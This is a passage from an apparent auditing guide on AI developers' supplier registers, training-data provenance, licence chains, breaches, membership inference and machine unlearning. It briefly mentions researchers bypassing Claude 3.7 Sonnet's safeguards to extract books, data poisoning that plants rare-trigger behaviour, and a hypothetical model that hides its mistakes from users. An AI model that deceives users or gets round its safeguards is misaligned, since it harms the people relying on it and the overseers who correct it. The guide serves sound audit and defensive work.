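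The inventory should also include a hash of the model file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can use it to check the version field. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide from the software vendor Redwerk, also lists a hash for dataset entries, along with provenance and a licence.

Two formats for these inventories are in wide use. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, gained AI fields with version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) counts 20 fields for models, five of them compulsory, and 18 for datasets, six of them compulsory. An engineer can record who created a dataset, who supplied it, where the developer downloaded it and how it was collected. SPDX has separate fields for the licence the supplier declares and the licence the inventory's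 author concludes applies, which is useful because suppliers' labels are often wrong.

The other format is CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. The worked example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a text-to-speech model, names the base model it came from and links to a separate entry for its training data. However, the version given for that data is just "SNAPSHOT". An auditor who found this in a real inventory would know that the developer used the dataset, but not which copy.

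These formats are good for describing what went into a model, but much less useful for describing the deal behind it. A licence field suits a standard public licence that anyone can look up by name. The archive licence is a private contract, so a reader who saw only its title in an inventory wouldn't learn about the one-year deadline for putting a model on sale. CycloneDX entries can also cover hardware, but a list of 100,000 accelerators doesn't include the cost of leaving them idle for ten days. An engineer could add such terms as a comment, but Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that information in free-text fields is harder to trace and to process automatically.

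Some of these gaps are deliberate. The group that wrote the SPDX fields considered 103 candidates. After practitioners objected to drafts that tried to capture everything, it kept the ones that real projects were likely to fill in.

Even the fields that exist are often empty. When a large software company tried to fill in SPDX entries for other companies' models automatically, using websites and online databases, it filled 40% of the fields. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) reported that many AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Practice may have improved since then, but people promoting a format have little reason to exaggerate its problems.

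An auditor can use one of these inventories to fill in the supplier, asset and version fields, and sometimes the licence. The G7 group wants every inventory to state when it was made, which helps because one made before training lists what the engineers planned to use.

### The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines and ISO/IEC 42001

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover many of the same topics as the register. The Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud computing, wrote them for auditors of companies that train models. The guidelines are voluntary, but an engagement letter could specify them as the standard for this part of an audit.

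The auditor confirms that the developer keeps a central, current inventory of every outside company involved in developing, training, deploying or maintaining a model. The inventory should include data providers, computing infrastructure and connections to other companies' services. The auditor also checks that supplier contracts cover logging, incidents, audit rights and termination, among other subjects, and that the developer reviews its main supply agreements at least once a year.

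The data checks are more detailed. The auditor looks for the licensing terms and usage restrictions on outside datasets, and for records that trace training data from its source, through every change, into the model. The auditor also checks that contracts with data providers set out duties to keep or delete data, and that the developer deletes datasets once their permitted use ends and logs the deletions.

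A developer could pass all of these checks and have very little freedom to act on a safety concern. The compute rental would satisfy the item on ending the service if it had a clear termination clause, even if the clause required the developer to pay for all 90 days. A developer that destroyed the newspaper archive on time would pass the deletion check, even if investigators then had to work without it. So the auditor also has to ask how these terms affect each safety decision.

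ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Under its general controls, the organisation should document how it acquires data and what computing resources its AI systems use. It should also have a process for recording where the data came from, and make sure that what it buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. An independent body can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

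An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be weak evidence about suppliers, because an organisation can leave out controls if it justifies doing so, and can limit the certificate to part of its business. The auditor should ask for the *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls the organisation adopted and explains why it left out the others. If the supplier and provenance controls are missing, or the certificate covers only a customer chatbot, it provides almost no evidence about the archive licence. SPDX has a field for standards such as this one, but an entry there is only the developer's claim to comply.

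### Finding what the developer left out

To find items missing from the register, the auditor has to start from records made for some other purpose and check that each item in them is also in the register, because comparing each row with its contract can't reveal a missing row. For models, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that the auditor compare the developer's inventory with its training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The same method works for suppliers.

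| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Suppliers that no engineer mentioned, including small ones on a company card | Free data and models; deals paid for in shares or services |
| Cloud bills | Extra accounts, and purchases through the provider's online marketplace | Machines that a partner pays for |
| Storage listings | Datasets, with their sizes and arrival dates | Anything the developer has deleted |
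| Download logs | Models and datasets from public websites | Data that arrived on a hard drive; downloads older than the log |
| Training configurations | The folders and starting weights that a training run used | Models and data that engineers used only to prepare the training text |

Suppose the example developer's full register, with all its public datasets and minor tools, has 2,000 rows. The configuration files for its latest training run name 212 data folders, and the auditor can match 205 of them to the register. Of the other seven, five are renamed copies of listed datasets, one contains material that the developer wrote itself, and one contains forum posts that a contractor collected. The payments ledger lists this contractor under "consulting", so neither the ledger nor the configuration files would have been enough on their own.

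The download log also lists a small free model that engineers used to remove weapons instructions from the training text. There was no invoice for it, and it doesn't appear in the training configuration because it ran before training started. Its licence allows only research use, so its owner could object if the developer used it again when retraining.

The auditor should watch staff run these searches, since someone who wanted to hide a dataset could leave its folder out of the results. The auditor can get cloud bills directly from the provider if the developer agrees. Checking the hours on those bills against the training runs is a separate test. Most omissions will probably be bookkeeping errors. The auditor should be more concerned if the missing rows all come from one team or one supplier, or if the developer can't explain where a dataset came from.

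### Ranking entries by their effect on safety decisions

Nobody will read all 2,000 contracts closely, so the auditor needs to decide which to read first. Sorting by price is easy and identifies the contracts that put the most financial pressure on managers. At a fictional $2 an hour, the example developer's compute rental costs $432 million, and ten idle days would waste $48 million of that. But sorting by price would put the free model that removed weapons instructions last, even though the developer may need it to retrain safely.

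*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors, who report to a company's board, choose what to examine according to risk instead of visiting each department in turn. An auditor of dependencies can similarly rate each row against each of the five safety decisions, where 0 means the dependency has no effect on the decision, 1 means it could make the decision slower or more expensive, and 2 means it could prevent the developer from carrying it out.

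The auditor should then sort the rows by their highest rating, using price to break ties. Sorting by the sum of the ratings would be a mistake, because a software subscription that made all five decisions slightly more expensive would score 5, while an account whose closure made retraining impossible would score only 2.

The auditor has to assign these ratings before reading most of the contracts, so they should depend on what each asset does. The auditor can ask an engineer what would happen if the asset disappeared tomorrow, or if the developer had to keep paying for it without using it. Rows that share a supplier also need a joint rating. If the cloud provider also stores the archive and the model's weights, a dispute over rent could affect the compute, the archive and the weights.

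### Which contracts to read and which to sample

For most of the register, a random sample can show whether the entries are generally reliable. The auditor first decides what counts as a defect, for example an end date that differs from the one in the contract. Suppose 5% of the entries are defective. Each entry picked then has a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that 59 picks are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one defect.

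This calculation treats the picks as independent, which is close enough for a large register. If the register has 2,000 rows, 100 of them defective, and no row is picked twice, the chance is slightly higher, at 95.4%.

A clean sample of 59 rows is good evidence that fewer than one row in 20 is defective, but weak evidence that almost none are. If 1% of the rows were defective, a sample of that size would find a defect only about 45% of the time, and the auditor would need to check 299 rows to have a 95% chance of finding one. The sample can't include a dependency that is missing from the register, so the completeness checks have to come first.

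Random sampling is a very bad way to find one important contract. If only the compute rental could stop the example developer from pausing, a sample of 59 from 2,000 rows has a 59/2,000 chance of including it, which is about 3%. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 1,900 contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance deals with a similar problem in its check on data inventories, where the sample must include some sensitive and personal data. For supplier contracts, the auditor should go further and read all of the following:

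- every contract for computers that train models or hold unreleased weights
- the terms for any base model, and for any model whose answers the developer trained on
- anything with a rating of 2, or with no realistic substitute
- data contracts with a duty to delete, return or keep data, and any that end before the next audit
- the terms for any outside model or data that the developer uses as a safeguard
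- whatever the completeness checks turned up, and every row where an important field is unknown

At the example developer this might come to 40 rows, leaving 1,960 from which to draw the random sample of 59. The auditor should report the two sets of results separately. Ten defects among the 40 wouldn't mean that a quarter of the register is wrong, because the auditor chose rows that looked important or doubtful.

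If the developer can't find a contract that the auditor picked at random, the auditor shouldn't replace it with another. Missing contracts may be worse than the rest, and replacing them would make the register look more reliable than it is. International Standard on Auditing 530 requires a financial auditor who can't check a sampled item in any other way to count it as a defect, and an auditor of dependencies should do the same. If the missing contract is one of the 40, the auditor should also record a scope limitation and name the safety decisions it could affect.

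## Tracing where training data came from and which licence covers it

The example developer made a late addition to its register, a folder of forum posts that a contractor collected. Nobody on the staff knows where the contractor got them. If the developer later decides to delete posts that explain how to make poisons, it will need to know which copies it holds and what is in them. If it has to retrain the model, it will need to know whether it may reuse the posts. A forum member with a copyright claim could also demand that the developer stop using the posts while investigators are still examining them.

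### Following one dataset back to its sources

The auditor should start from the copy that the developer trained on, which may differ from the copy in the contract. The training configuration names the folder that holds it, and the auditor can compare the hashes of the files there with those of the contractor's delivery. If the hashes match, the copies are identical. Often they won't match, because engineers remove duplicates and formatting before training. In that case, the auditor can draw 200 posts at random from the folder and search for each one in the delivery. If 12 are missing, roughly 6% of the folder probably came from somewhere else, which the auditor then needs to trace.

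From there the auditor works backwards, asking at each step who supplied the data, under what document, and whether that party had the rights it claimed to pass on. The fictional chain for the forum posts is below, oldest step first.

| Step | Document | What this party could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Members write posts on a forum | The forum's terms of use | Members keep their copyright but let the forum store and display the posts |
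| A researcher copies nine million posts | None | No rights in the posts |
| The researcher uploads them to a public hosting site | An "Apache-2.0" label | Rights in the researcher's own notes and arrangement |
| The contractor downloads, cleans and delivers them | A consulting agreement, with a promise that the contractor owns everything it delivers | Rights in its own cleaning work |

The researcher chose Apache-2.0, a standard public licence that allows almost any use, but didn't write the posts, and nobody can license rights they don't hold. The contractor's promise isn't permission from the people who wrote the posts either, but it is slightly more useful. If a forum member sued, the developer could claim against the contractor, provided the contractor, a small consulting firm, could pay.

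Training without permission may still be lawful. In the United States, a developer can argue fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) note in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that Meta won a partial judgment on fair use in 2025, while Ross Intelligence lost when it raised the defence against Thomson Reuters. An auditor shouldn't try to settle whether the training was lawful, but can record what the developer relies on for each source (a contract, a public licence, a legal exception or nothing identifiable) and when someone in the legal department approved it. A fair-use memo written before the training run is much better evidence than one written in the week of the audit.

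How a developer got its copy of a work can matter as much as what it did with it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under the permissive MIT licence. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Two developers that train on the same novel could therefore face very different claims if one bought it and the other downloaded it from a pirate site. The auditor needs purchase records and download logs to tell which happened.

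### How far to trust public licence labels

Most public datasets reach developers through hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where the person who uploads a dataset chooses its licence label. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often listed the wrong one for the rest.

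Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have since traced licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that use those models. They linked datasets to models through the models' descriptions on Hugging Face. They found applications by searching the code-sharing site GitHub and checking that each program loaded the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether each licence was compatible with the one before it. The 2026 papers on permissive-washing and licence laundering looked for missing licence texts and changes in the type of licence.

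| | September 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models; 136,375 GitHub repositories | 124,278 dataset–model–application chains, of which 28,724 had permissive labels throughout | 232,270 chains covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications |
| Test | Compared pairs of licences against a compatibility table | Searched the permissive chains for the full licence text and a copyright notice | Sorted licences into seven categories and followed each category down the chain |
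| Main result | 35.5% of links from model to application broke the model's licence | 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lacked the full licence text | 62.3% of chains included at least one item with no declared licence |

The 35.5% rate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the licence compatibility table used. When Jewitt and colleagues ran the same links through a European Commission table, the rate fell to 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. In their original count, 84.9% of the violations involved licences written specially for AI models, which can ban uses such as surveillance. They treated these licences as requiring an application to carry over the original terms. A lawyer who thought that a program could load a model without taking on that duty would count far fewer violations.

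The results on missing texts are more reliable, because a licence file is either present or absent. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. The search relied on file names, which found about 94% of what a full scan would have found, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed ones had both. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, though they add that they aren't lawyers. That seems a little strong where the owner chose the label, since a company that marked its own dataset "MIT" would find it hard to sue someone who relied on that label. The missing text is more worrying where the uploader doesn't own the data, because it may be one of several signs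 that nobody checked the rights to it.

*Share-alike* licences, which are stricter than permissive ones, require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. In the July study, 739 of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset (4.7%) still had a share-alike licence at the application. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of the 21 datasets in its declared training data, nine have no licence and three are share-alike.

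Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so a lost licence label isn't always a breach. The chain counts also give popular datasets far more weight than obscure ones. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on a dataset without one. This concentration helps auditors, because careful research into a few dozen famous datasets, such as ImageNet-1K and BookCorpus, would resolve many entries in many developers' registers, and an auditing firm could reuse it for every client.

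These studies of licence labels don't measure how often private contracts are defective. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and developers of closed models usually keep theirs secret. A negotiated licence for a newspaper archive is signed and has a lawyer on each side, so it may well be more reliable than a label somebody picked from a menu. But it can also have problems that no study of labels would detect, such as a side letter that cancels many of its terms.

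### Checking what a private supplier had the right to license

The newspaper group that licensed its archive to the example developer didn't write everything in it. Suppose the archive holds four million items, of which staff wrote 3.1 million, news agencies supplied 520,000, freelancers wrote 300,000 and readers sent in 80,000 letters. The group normally owns what its staff wrote. The agency contracts may let it print the stories but not license them to anyone else. Freelance articles are a known legal risk because in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without separate permission. A 1995 freelance contract that doesn't mention databases is even less likely to mention AI training.

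The developer has no right to inspect the group's files, but the auditor can still learn a lot without one. Agency stories usually carry the agency's name, so a search of the text gives a rough count. Freelancers' bylines are harder to separate from those of staff, so the auditor can ask the group, by external confirmation, which standard freelance contracts it used in which years. The auditor can then read four or five templates instead of 300,000 agreements. The auditor should also ask for a small random sample of signed contracts, in case editors changed the template for favoured writers.

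Many licences also include an *indemnity*, a promise by the supplier to cover the developer's losses if someone else turns out to own the material. Its value depends on the cap. In the United States, statutory damages are normally at least $750 for each infringed work, but they are available only for works that the owner registered in time. If a tenth of the freelance articles (30,000) qualified and a court rejected fair use, the developer would owe at least 30,000 × $750 = $22.5 million. An indemnity capped at $5 million would leave it to pay at least $17.5 million itself. Managers who know this may be reluctant to retrain on the archive, even if retraining is the safest way to fix the model.

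Besides copyright, a seller may lack the right to pass on personal information. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, it put its internal records, including 80,000 email accounts and 500 million messages, up for sale as training data. Google bid $10 million and Micro1, a data company, bid more. The flight attendants' union objected in court that the sale included its members' private information, and the sale is on hold, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026). The union wants the identifying details removed but isn't trying to cancel the auction. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports the objection, doubts that anonymising will be enough, because people mention medical appointments and family problems in ordinary emails. An auditor who found a dataset like this in a register would need the court's order as well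 as the sale contract.

Suppliers may also resell data to other developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes American data companies that buy other firms' code repositories to build training exercises, and names Mercor and Surge AI among those selling data to Chinese AI labs. A developer that paid for exclusive use should ask its supplier to confirm in writing who else has received the material. Each repository also has its own chain of rights, because a company's code nearly always includes components that outsiders wrote.

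### Data that contractors wrote, and the Mercor breach

Developers also pay people to write training data from scratch. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to do this. The chain of rights ought to be short, with the expert assigning the copyright to Mercor and Mercor assigning or licensing it to the developer. An auditor can check both agreements in an afternoon, although experts in different countries may have signed different versions of the first.

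Licences are harder to trace when contractors submit work from other jobs. OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relies on a Wired report. OpenAI gave them a tool for removing confidential and personal details. But a consultant who made a slide deck for an employer usually doesn't own it, and deleting the client's name doesn't change that. The auditor should sample the uploads, ask what evidence the developer has that each contractor could grant the rights, and treat a ticked box declaring ownership as weak evidence.

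Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter sent to its experts on 25 June, confirms that an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. The intruder got in through malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that thousands of companies use to connect their software to AI services. The letter covers the experts' personal information and doesn't mention customers' datasets.

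Whether the intruder took those datasets is still unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported unconfirmed online claims that the breach had exposed them, along with details of customers' secret projects. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* said the theft had very likely exposed customers' information, but based this on a sample of allegedly stolen messages and videos. It also reported that contractors had filed five lawsuits and that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor. By July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, was reporting that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach.

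Suppose the example developer had bought data from Mercor that spring. Its auditor would want written confirmation from Mercor of whether the intruder downloaded the developer's files. The auditor would also want to know that nobody had altered them. Nobody has reported tampering, but someone who can download files may also be able to change them, and a few poisoned examples could teach a model bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations. If the developer had recorded the files' hashes before 24 March, the auditor could check for changes in minutes. Otherwise, the auditor would need to find an older backup.

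Suspending a supplier also suspends safety work if the supplier's experts are writing the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The register should therefore list a realistic substitute for contractors, as it does for chips.

### Testing whether a model saw particular data

Records can be missing or false, so an auditor may want to test the model itself. In *membership inference*, the tester tries to work out whether a given text was in the training data from how the model responds to it. Language models predict text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's loss is

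L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A low loss means that the text didn't surprise the model much, which may be because it trained on it. The simplest test picks a threshold and flags any text whose loss falls below it.

Some texts, such as weather reports, are easy to predict, however, so they have a low loss whether or not the model has seen them. Better tests compare the loss with that of *reference models*, which are similar models whose training data the tester knows. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods on a family of open models, and most did barely better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) used a much stronger method, training many reference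 models of up to a billion parameters. It beat chance, but under realistic conditions its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody is going to use this method to audit a frontier model, because it would mean training dozens of reference copies.

Even a test with a low false positive rate can mislead. Suppose it flags 10% of the articles that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. If 500 of 10,000 articles were in the data, it will flag 50 articles correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong.

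*Dataset inference* pools weak signals from many texts instead of judging each text separately. The tester compares the average loss on a suspect collection with the average on similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. If losses vary from article to article with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training lowered the average by only 0.02, then with 100 articles in each group the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07, which is too large to detect the effect. With 10,000 in each group it is about 0.007, and a gap of 0.02 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Maini and colleagues showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) that this pooling could separate texts that open models had trained on from held-out texts of the same kind.

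That 1% is right only if the two groups differ in nothing except whether the model was trained on them, so a false-positive rate is hard to establish. An outsider might compare the newspaper archive with articles published after training ended, but newer articles mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict and could alone produce a gap of 0.02. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr separated "seen" from "unseen" texts on several standard test sets better than the published methods did, without using the model. Unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, because they differ from the archive in never having been edited.

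An auditor inside the company has a better option, because developers often hold back a random slice of each dataset to measure progress. The held-back articles differ from the rest only by chance, so the auditor can run the test on them to see how often it gives a false alarm. The auditor has to be careful, since a held-back article may have a near-copy elsewhere in the training data. This method also doesn't help with a dataset that the developer denies having, because the auditor has no slice to test. If the developer lets the auditor search the training data, a plain text search will usually work better than any of these tests.

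A supplier can prepare better evidence in advance by planting markers. Before delivery, the newspaper group generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random and hides it in the archive. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the archive, the planted sentence has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, because it was picked at random. The random draw determines this false-positive rate, so the group doesn't need comparable articles. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of random planting in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024).

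Markers can fail because a model may not memorize them. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues hid made-up passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect medium-length passages that appeared 100 times. They could detect longer passages repeated many more times, with a score of 0.75, but a developer that removes duplicates would probably delete most of the copies. A detected marker also shows only that the text reached the model, not how. After a theft like the one at Mercor, the developer might have bought a stolen copy from someone else in good faith.

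If a model recites a long passage, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce whole books almost word for word. But famous books exist in thousands of copies online, and recitation doesn't show which copy the developer used. After *Bartz*, a good deal can depend on that. Failure to recite a text proves very little, since models memorise only a small part of the text they are trained on.

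### What the EU summary and California's AB 2013 make public

Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites.

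| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has commercial licences, and for which types of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies | No separate list |
| Output of other models | General-purpose models on the market that the developer used to generate data | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
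| Rights and personal data | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs | Whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information |

The European summary could show the example developer's archive licence only as a "yes" beside "text", while the Californian summary might name the newspaper group. Neither would include the licence terms that affect a safety decision, so a developer can publish two accurate summaries without disclosing that a contract stops it from retraining.

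Auditors can still use the summaries to catch inconsistencies. The example developer trained on two million answers from another company's model, so if that model is on the market, the developer's EU summary should name it. If the summary leaves it out, either the register or the summary is wrong, and the auditor should ask who prepared the summary and from what records. If a summary names a dataset that isn't in the register, the auditor should trace it the same way as the forum posts, starting from the copy the developer used.

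## Checking the duties that remain after data has been used

The example developer's licence for the newspaper archive ends on 31 March, about fourteen months after the archive arrived. Several of its terms (all fictional) still apply after that date, and some could interfere with a safety decision.

### Terms that outlast delivery

A licence may not make clear what the developer must stop doing when it expires. The developer can't train new models on the archive after 31 March, but that doesn't settle whether it can keep selling the models it has already trained. If the licence's only wording on expiry is "all rights end", the newspaper group could argue that sales must end too.

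Limits on reusing data in later models can discourage safety fixes. Suppose the licence lets the developer keep selling any model already on sale on 31 March, but treats a model that has had further training as a new one. If staff find in May that the model gives dangerous medical advice, they would normally fix it with a short round of training, but the licence would not cover the repaired model. The developer should ask the newspaper group to agree in writing that a safety repair doesn't create a new model, preferably before a repair is needed.

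The licence also requires the developer's chatbot to credit the newspaper when it draws on a story. An older version may lack the feature that adds the credit, so going back to it could breach the licence. For two years after the licence ends, the newspaper group may inspect the developer's records to check royalties and deletion, so the developer has to keep those records throughout that period, even after destroying the articles they describe.

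Confidentiality terms often last longest, and they can block safety evaluators. The archive licence bans the developer from showing the articles to any third party. An outside evaluator may want to search the training data to check whether the model had already seen the questions in a safety test, because a good score means very little if it had. A developer that has promised an evaluator access to its training data, as OpenAI has, can't share data that a licensor forbids it to show.

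The evaluator can sometimes get around the ban by writing the searches, watching the developer's staff run them, and leaving with only counts and file names. If the licence forbids even that, the developer needs the group's consent.

### The end of the news-archive licence

By 31 March the example developer has trained three versions of its model. The licence gives it 30 days to delete all copies of the archive, so it has until 30 April.

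| Version | How the developer made it | Status on 31 March | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained from scratch on the archive and other data | Withdrawn from sale in September; weights in storage | May the developer sell it again? |
| 2 | Further training of version 1, without the archive | On sale | Does the licence cover a model that learned from the archive only through version 1? |
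| 3 | Trained from scratch on a cleaned copy of the archive, and on 60,000 questions and answers that version 2 wrote from the articles | On sale since December | Must the developer delete the questions and answers too? |

The remaining duties depend largely on whether a model's weights count as a "copy" of the articles, and courts have disagreed about this. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because the weights didn't store the pictures. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised. The auditor should check whether the licence explicitly mentions weights. If it doesn't, the developer's lawyers should have written down their view before the deadline, and the auditor should read it.

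Developers are most likely to miss the deadline by accident because of backups. Suppose the developer deletes its main copy on 10 April and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The backup from 9 April would survive until 8 July, which is 69 days late. The developer could remove the archive from each backup, though some backup systems are designed to prevent this. If it encrypted the archive with a separate key from the start, it could destroy the key and make the backed-up copies unreadable. The auditor should check that the licence accepts this as deletion.

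Staff may also forget about the datasets they made from the archive.

| What the developer made | Can anyone read the articles from it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A tokenised copy, with each token stored as a number | Yes, after a simple conversion | Delete |
| 40,000 articles held back from training to measure progress | Yes | Delete, or get consent to keep them for testing |
| 60,000 questions and answers | Some sentences | Depends on whether the licence covers derived works |
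| Logs of safety tests that quote articles | Short passages | Remove the quotations and keep the scores |
| Hashes of the delivered files | No | Keep |

A signed statement that the developer has deleted everything is weak evidence. Before the deletion starts, the auditor should get a list of every storage location, pick 59 articles at random and note a distinctive sentence from each. Afterwards, the auditor can search for those sentences in plain and tokenised form. As with the register, a sample of 59 would probably catch a forgotten folder holding a random 5% of the archive.

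Now suppose that on 12 May staff discover that version 3 hides its mistakes from users. Version 1 never did this, so managers want to put it back on sale. The April deletion may have erased the whole storage folder that held version 1's weights. If the weights survive, the licence may still prevent this, because it only lets the developer keep selling models that were on sale when it ended, and version 1 wasn't. Staff would also want to repeat the safety tests on version 1, but some of those tests used articles that no longer exist.

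The auditor can find most of these problems by asking staff to start version 1 and run its usual tests before 30 April, while they can still replace anything missing.

### Removing the archive's influence from a model

Deleting the stored articles doesn't change the weights. To remove the archive's influence completely, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch without the archive. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to get the same result with less computation by altering the finished model.

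Write A for the training procedure, D for all the training data and S for the archive. Retraining without the archive gives A(D∖S). Training involves random choices, so A(D∖S) is a range of possible models, some more probable than others. An unlearning method U is *exact* if it produces the same models with the same probabilities. A looser standard allows a small difference. For any set of models M,

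P[U(A(D), S) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D∖S) ∈ M] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the method is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, unlearning can make no outcome more than about 10.5% likelier than retraining would.

Developers can achieve exact unlearning if they plan for it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If the archive were confined to one of 20 equal parts, the developer would need to retrain only one of the 20 models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to language models of up to 37 billion parameters. It trains a separate module on each data owner's material, so removing a module withdraws that owner's data without further training. This would suit a licence with a known end date, but the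 example developer mixed the archive with its other training data.

For an ordinary model, there are only approximate ways to remove data, such as training the model to predict the unwanted text badly. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods on models with seven billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to recite the text or answer questions about it. However, with all but one method, an outsider could still tell that the model had trained on the text. The methods also often made the models worse at other things, and they worked poorly for large removals or several removal requests in a row.

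The removed knowledge also comes back fairly easily. Companies often *quantise* a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that after unlearning designed to protect their other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after heavy quantisation. A developer could pass an unlearning test with the full model and then sell a compressed one that retains most of the archive.

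*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that an auditor could use. After unlearning, the tester retrains the model on some of the removed facts and asks about the others. If the facts are independent, the model can't work out the second group from the first, so if it does better than guessing, some of those facts were probably still in the weights. Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the original accuracy this way. For the archive, the auditor could take 1,000 facts from local stories that appeared nowhere else, retrain on 500 and ask about the rest. The test has to be run on a copy of the model, and somebody has to keep the 1,000 facts after the archive is gone.

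Passing such a test wouldn't prove that unlearning was complete. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training with and without a particular item can lead to the same weights, so an auditor can't tell from the weights alone what a developer did and also needs the logs of the unlearning procedure.

One newer method holds up better. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied unlearning to a model and then trained a partly scrambled copy on its outputs. In small experiments, the copy resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, but the method took 60–80% as much computation as retraining, so a developer that still has the data might as well retrain. Ordinary unlearning is a reasonable stopgap that makes a model less likely to quote the articles, but an auditor shouldn't accept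 it as a substitute for retraining.

### What Anthropic had to destroy in Bartz

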